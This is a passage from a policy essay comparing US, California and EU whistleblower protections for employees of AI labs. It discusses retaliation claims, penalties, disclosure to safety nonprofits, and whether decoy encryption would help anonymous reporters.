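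The bill sets no threshold of 50 casualties for protection. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out that federal employees have long had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn that it could fail to protect evaluators contracted to test models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53.

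According to LegisLetter's June 2026 update, the bill had seen no action since it went to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A draft from Representative Jay Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on retaliation. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 October that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress. As of December 2026, none of the three proposals appears to have become law.

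| Person | Danger that breaks no law | Breach of the law | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee in California | If catastrophic | Yes | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues |
| Other employee in California | No | Yes | Government agencies, superiors, some colleagues |
| Contractor or evaluator in California | No | No | None |
| Worker under EU law | Generally not | Yes, for EU law | Employer, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
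| AI employee under Grassley's bill | If substantial and specific | Yes, but perhaps not state AI law | Congress, Justice Department, superiors |

### Telling a private safety group

None of the American rows in the table includes a safety nonprofit or a newspaper. In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock wrote after OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who tell "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one.

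He seems to be right about current law. OpenAI's policy makes the same distinction, allowing staff to approach any outside authority but treating unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The three researchers deny any unauthorised disclosure. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Their dispute may therefore depend on what their jobs allowed them to say rather than on whistleblower law.

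It is harder to say whether the law should stay this way. Bullock's post does not argue for his view, but there are good reasons for it. California's Attorney General must weigh trade secrets and national security before passing a report on, a duty that private groups do not have. An employee free to choose any recipient could also pick one that is careless or friendly with a competitor.

Representative Greg Casar took the opposite side after the dismissals, writing that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". That is a political judgement and does not answer Bullock's legal point. The 2024 letter makes a better argument, that staff should be free to warn the public as long as they lack an adequate confidential process. LawAI, where Bullock works, also lists SB 53's lack of explicit protection for public disclosure, even when danger may be imminent, as one of the law's limitations.

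Expertise is another reason to allow some outside disclosure. LawAI says that the Attorney General's office needs specialists to judge AI risks and has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law. A covered employee could follow SB 53 exactly and send a warning to officials who neither understand it nor have the power to act on it, when researchers at METR or Redwood might understand it the same day.

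According to OpenAI's European appendix, the EU's whistleblower directive may protect disclosure to the media or civil society organisations in three situations: the reporter has already told the company or an authority, and neither acted in time; she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest; or she reasonably believes that going to the authority would expose her to retaliation or lead someone to hide evidence. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin might therefore be able to take an ignored warning to a safety group, while a colleague in San Francisco could lose her job for sending the same message.

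The European rule looks better than either a general right to tell any private group or no right at all. It gives the company and the regulator both a chance and a reason to act before secrets are disclosed more widely. But its conditions are vague enough that a careful employee would still want legal advice.

### What the law needs and what secrecy takes away

Legal protection starts to matter when an employer knows or suspects who reported. Until then, the person reporting depends on secrecy. That secrecy can later weaken a legal claim, because a dismissed researcher who sues has to show that her report was connected to her dismissal, and her employer can more easily deny knowing about the report if she hid it well.

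SB 53 makes the rest of the case easier for a covered employee. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation, and the court must consider whether the case is making her colleagues afraid to speak up.

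California's general whistleblower law also applies when an employer "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information", so it covers retaliation based only on suspicion. SB 53's section on catastrophic risks refers only to retaliation "for disclosing". A researcher whom a company wrongly suspects of reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger may therefore have a weaker claim than the person who reported it.

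Proving retaliation remains the main obstacle. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the timing alone is not enough to decide.

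The size of the penalty matters as well. Let B be what a company expects to gain by removing a reporter, q the chance that she proves retaliation, and D what losing would cost the company. If it cares only about money, the law deters it when

$$qD>B.$$

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. Grassley's bill would cost the company more. If a researcher earning $400,000 a year won after two years, double back pay would come to $1.6 million. If she had a 25% chance of winning, the company's expected loss would be $400,000, compared with $2,500 for the same chance of the maximum California fine.

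Lawsuits can make up some of the difference in California, but how much is disputed. LawAI says a reporter who wins can get damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts long and expensive litigation over what a reporter could recover. The law lets the court make the company pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees, but this helps only if she can keep the case going until she wins.

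An insider who wants both anonymity and legal protection needs to stay hidden from her employer but be able to prove to a court later that she wrote the report and when. Anonymous reporting lines that let the recipient write back may help, because she keeps access to the case and the operator has a dated copy. Deniable encryption would remove this proof of authorship and date.

### Would a decoy add anything?

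On OpenAI's Integrity Line, a decoy login would be pointless, because the employer runs the line and Compliance already has the real report.

A decoy key has no obvious use with the California hotline either. A caller has no inbox that she could be pressured to open, and a decoy key won't explain the call if her employer finds it in her phone's history. She may do better to tell her employer that she made a protected report, because it then cannot claim later that it did not know.

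A decoy would also weaken any lawsuit she might bring. SB 53 lets a developer defend itself by proving that it had a legitimate, independent reason for the dismissal, and the company could easily cite her deception of its investigators. Her lawyer could reply that she lied only because the company was trying to identify a whistleblower. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, so she would be risking her job and her lawsuit by relying on it.

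The EU tool looks more suitable, since an independent body runs it and a reporter can return to her case. But few AI researchers have innocent correspondence with the AI Office for a decoy inbox to imitate, so an employer that found the login would already know most of what it wanted. Psst's safe has a similar problem. Until the nonprofit releases a report, the employer has no leak to trace and little reason to demand a password. Afterwards, the employer can start its search for the source with the people who knew the information.

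The remaining disclosures are those to private groups and journalists. American law doesn't protect these, so an insider would lose no legal protection by using a decoy. A decoy is most tempting here, but her employer could still punish her for it. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, regardless of what is sent, and giving false answers to the company's investigators would be a second ground for punishment.

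A law could instead forbid employers to try to identify anonymous reporters. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who breach a reporter's confidentiality, while California leaves companies free to try to unmask an anonymous colleague. A ban on unmasking would need exceptions, because a lab must be able to trace stolen model weights. Within those limits, it would spare innocent colleagues from having to unlock their phones and hope that the company believed them, which no decoy can do.
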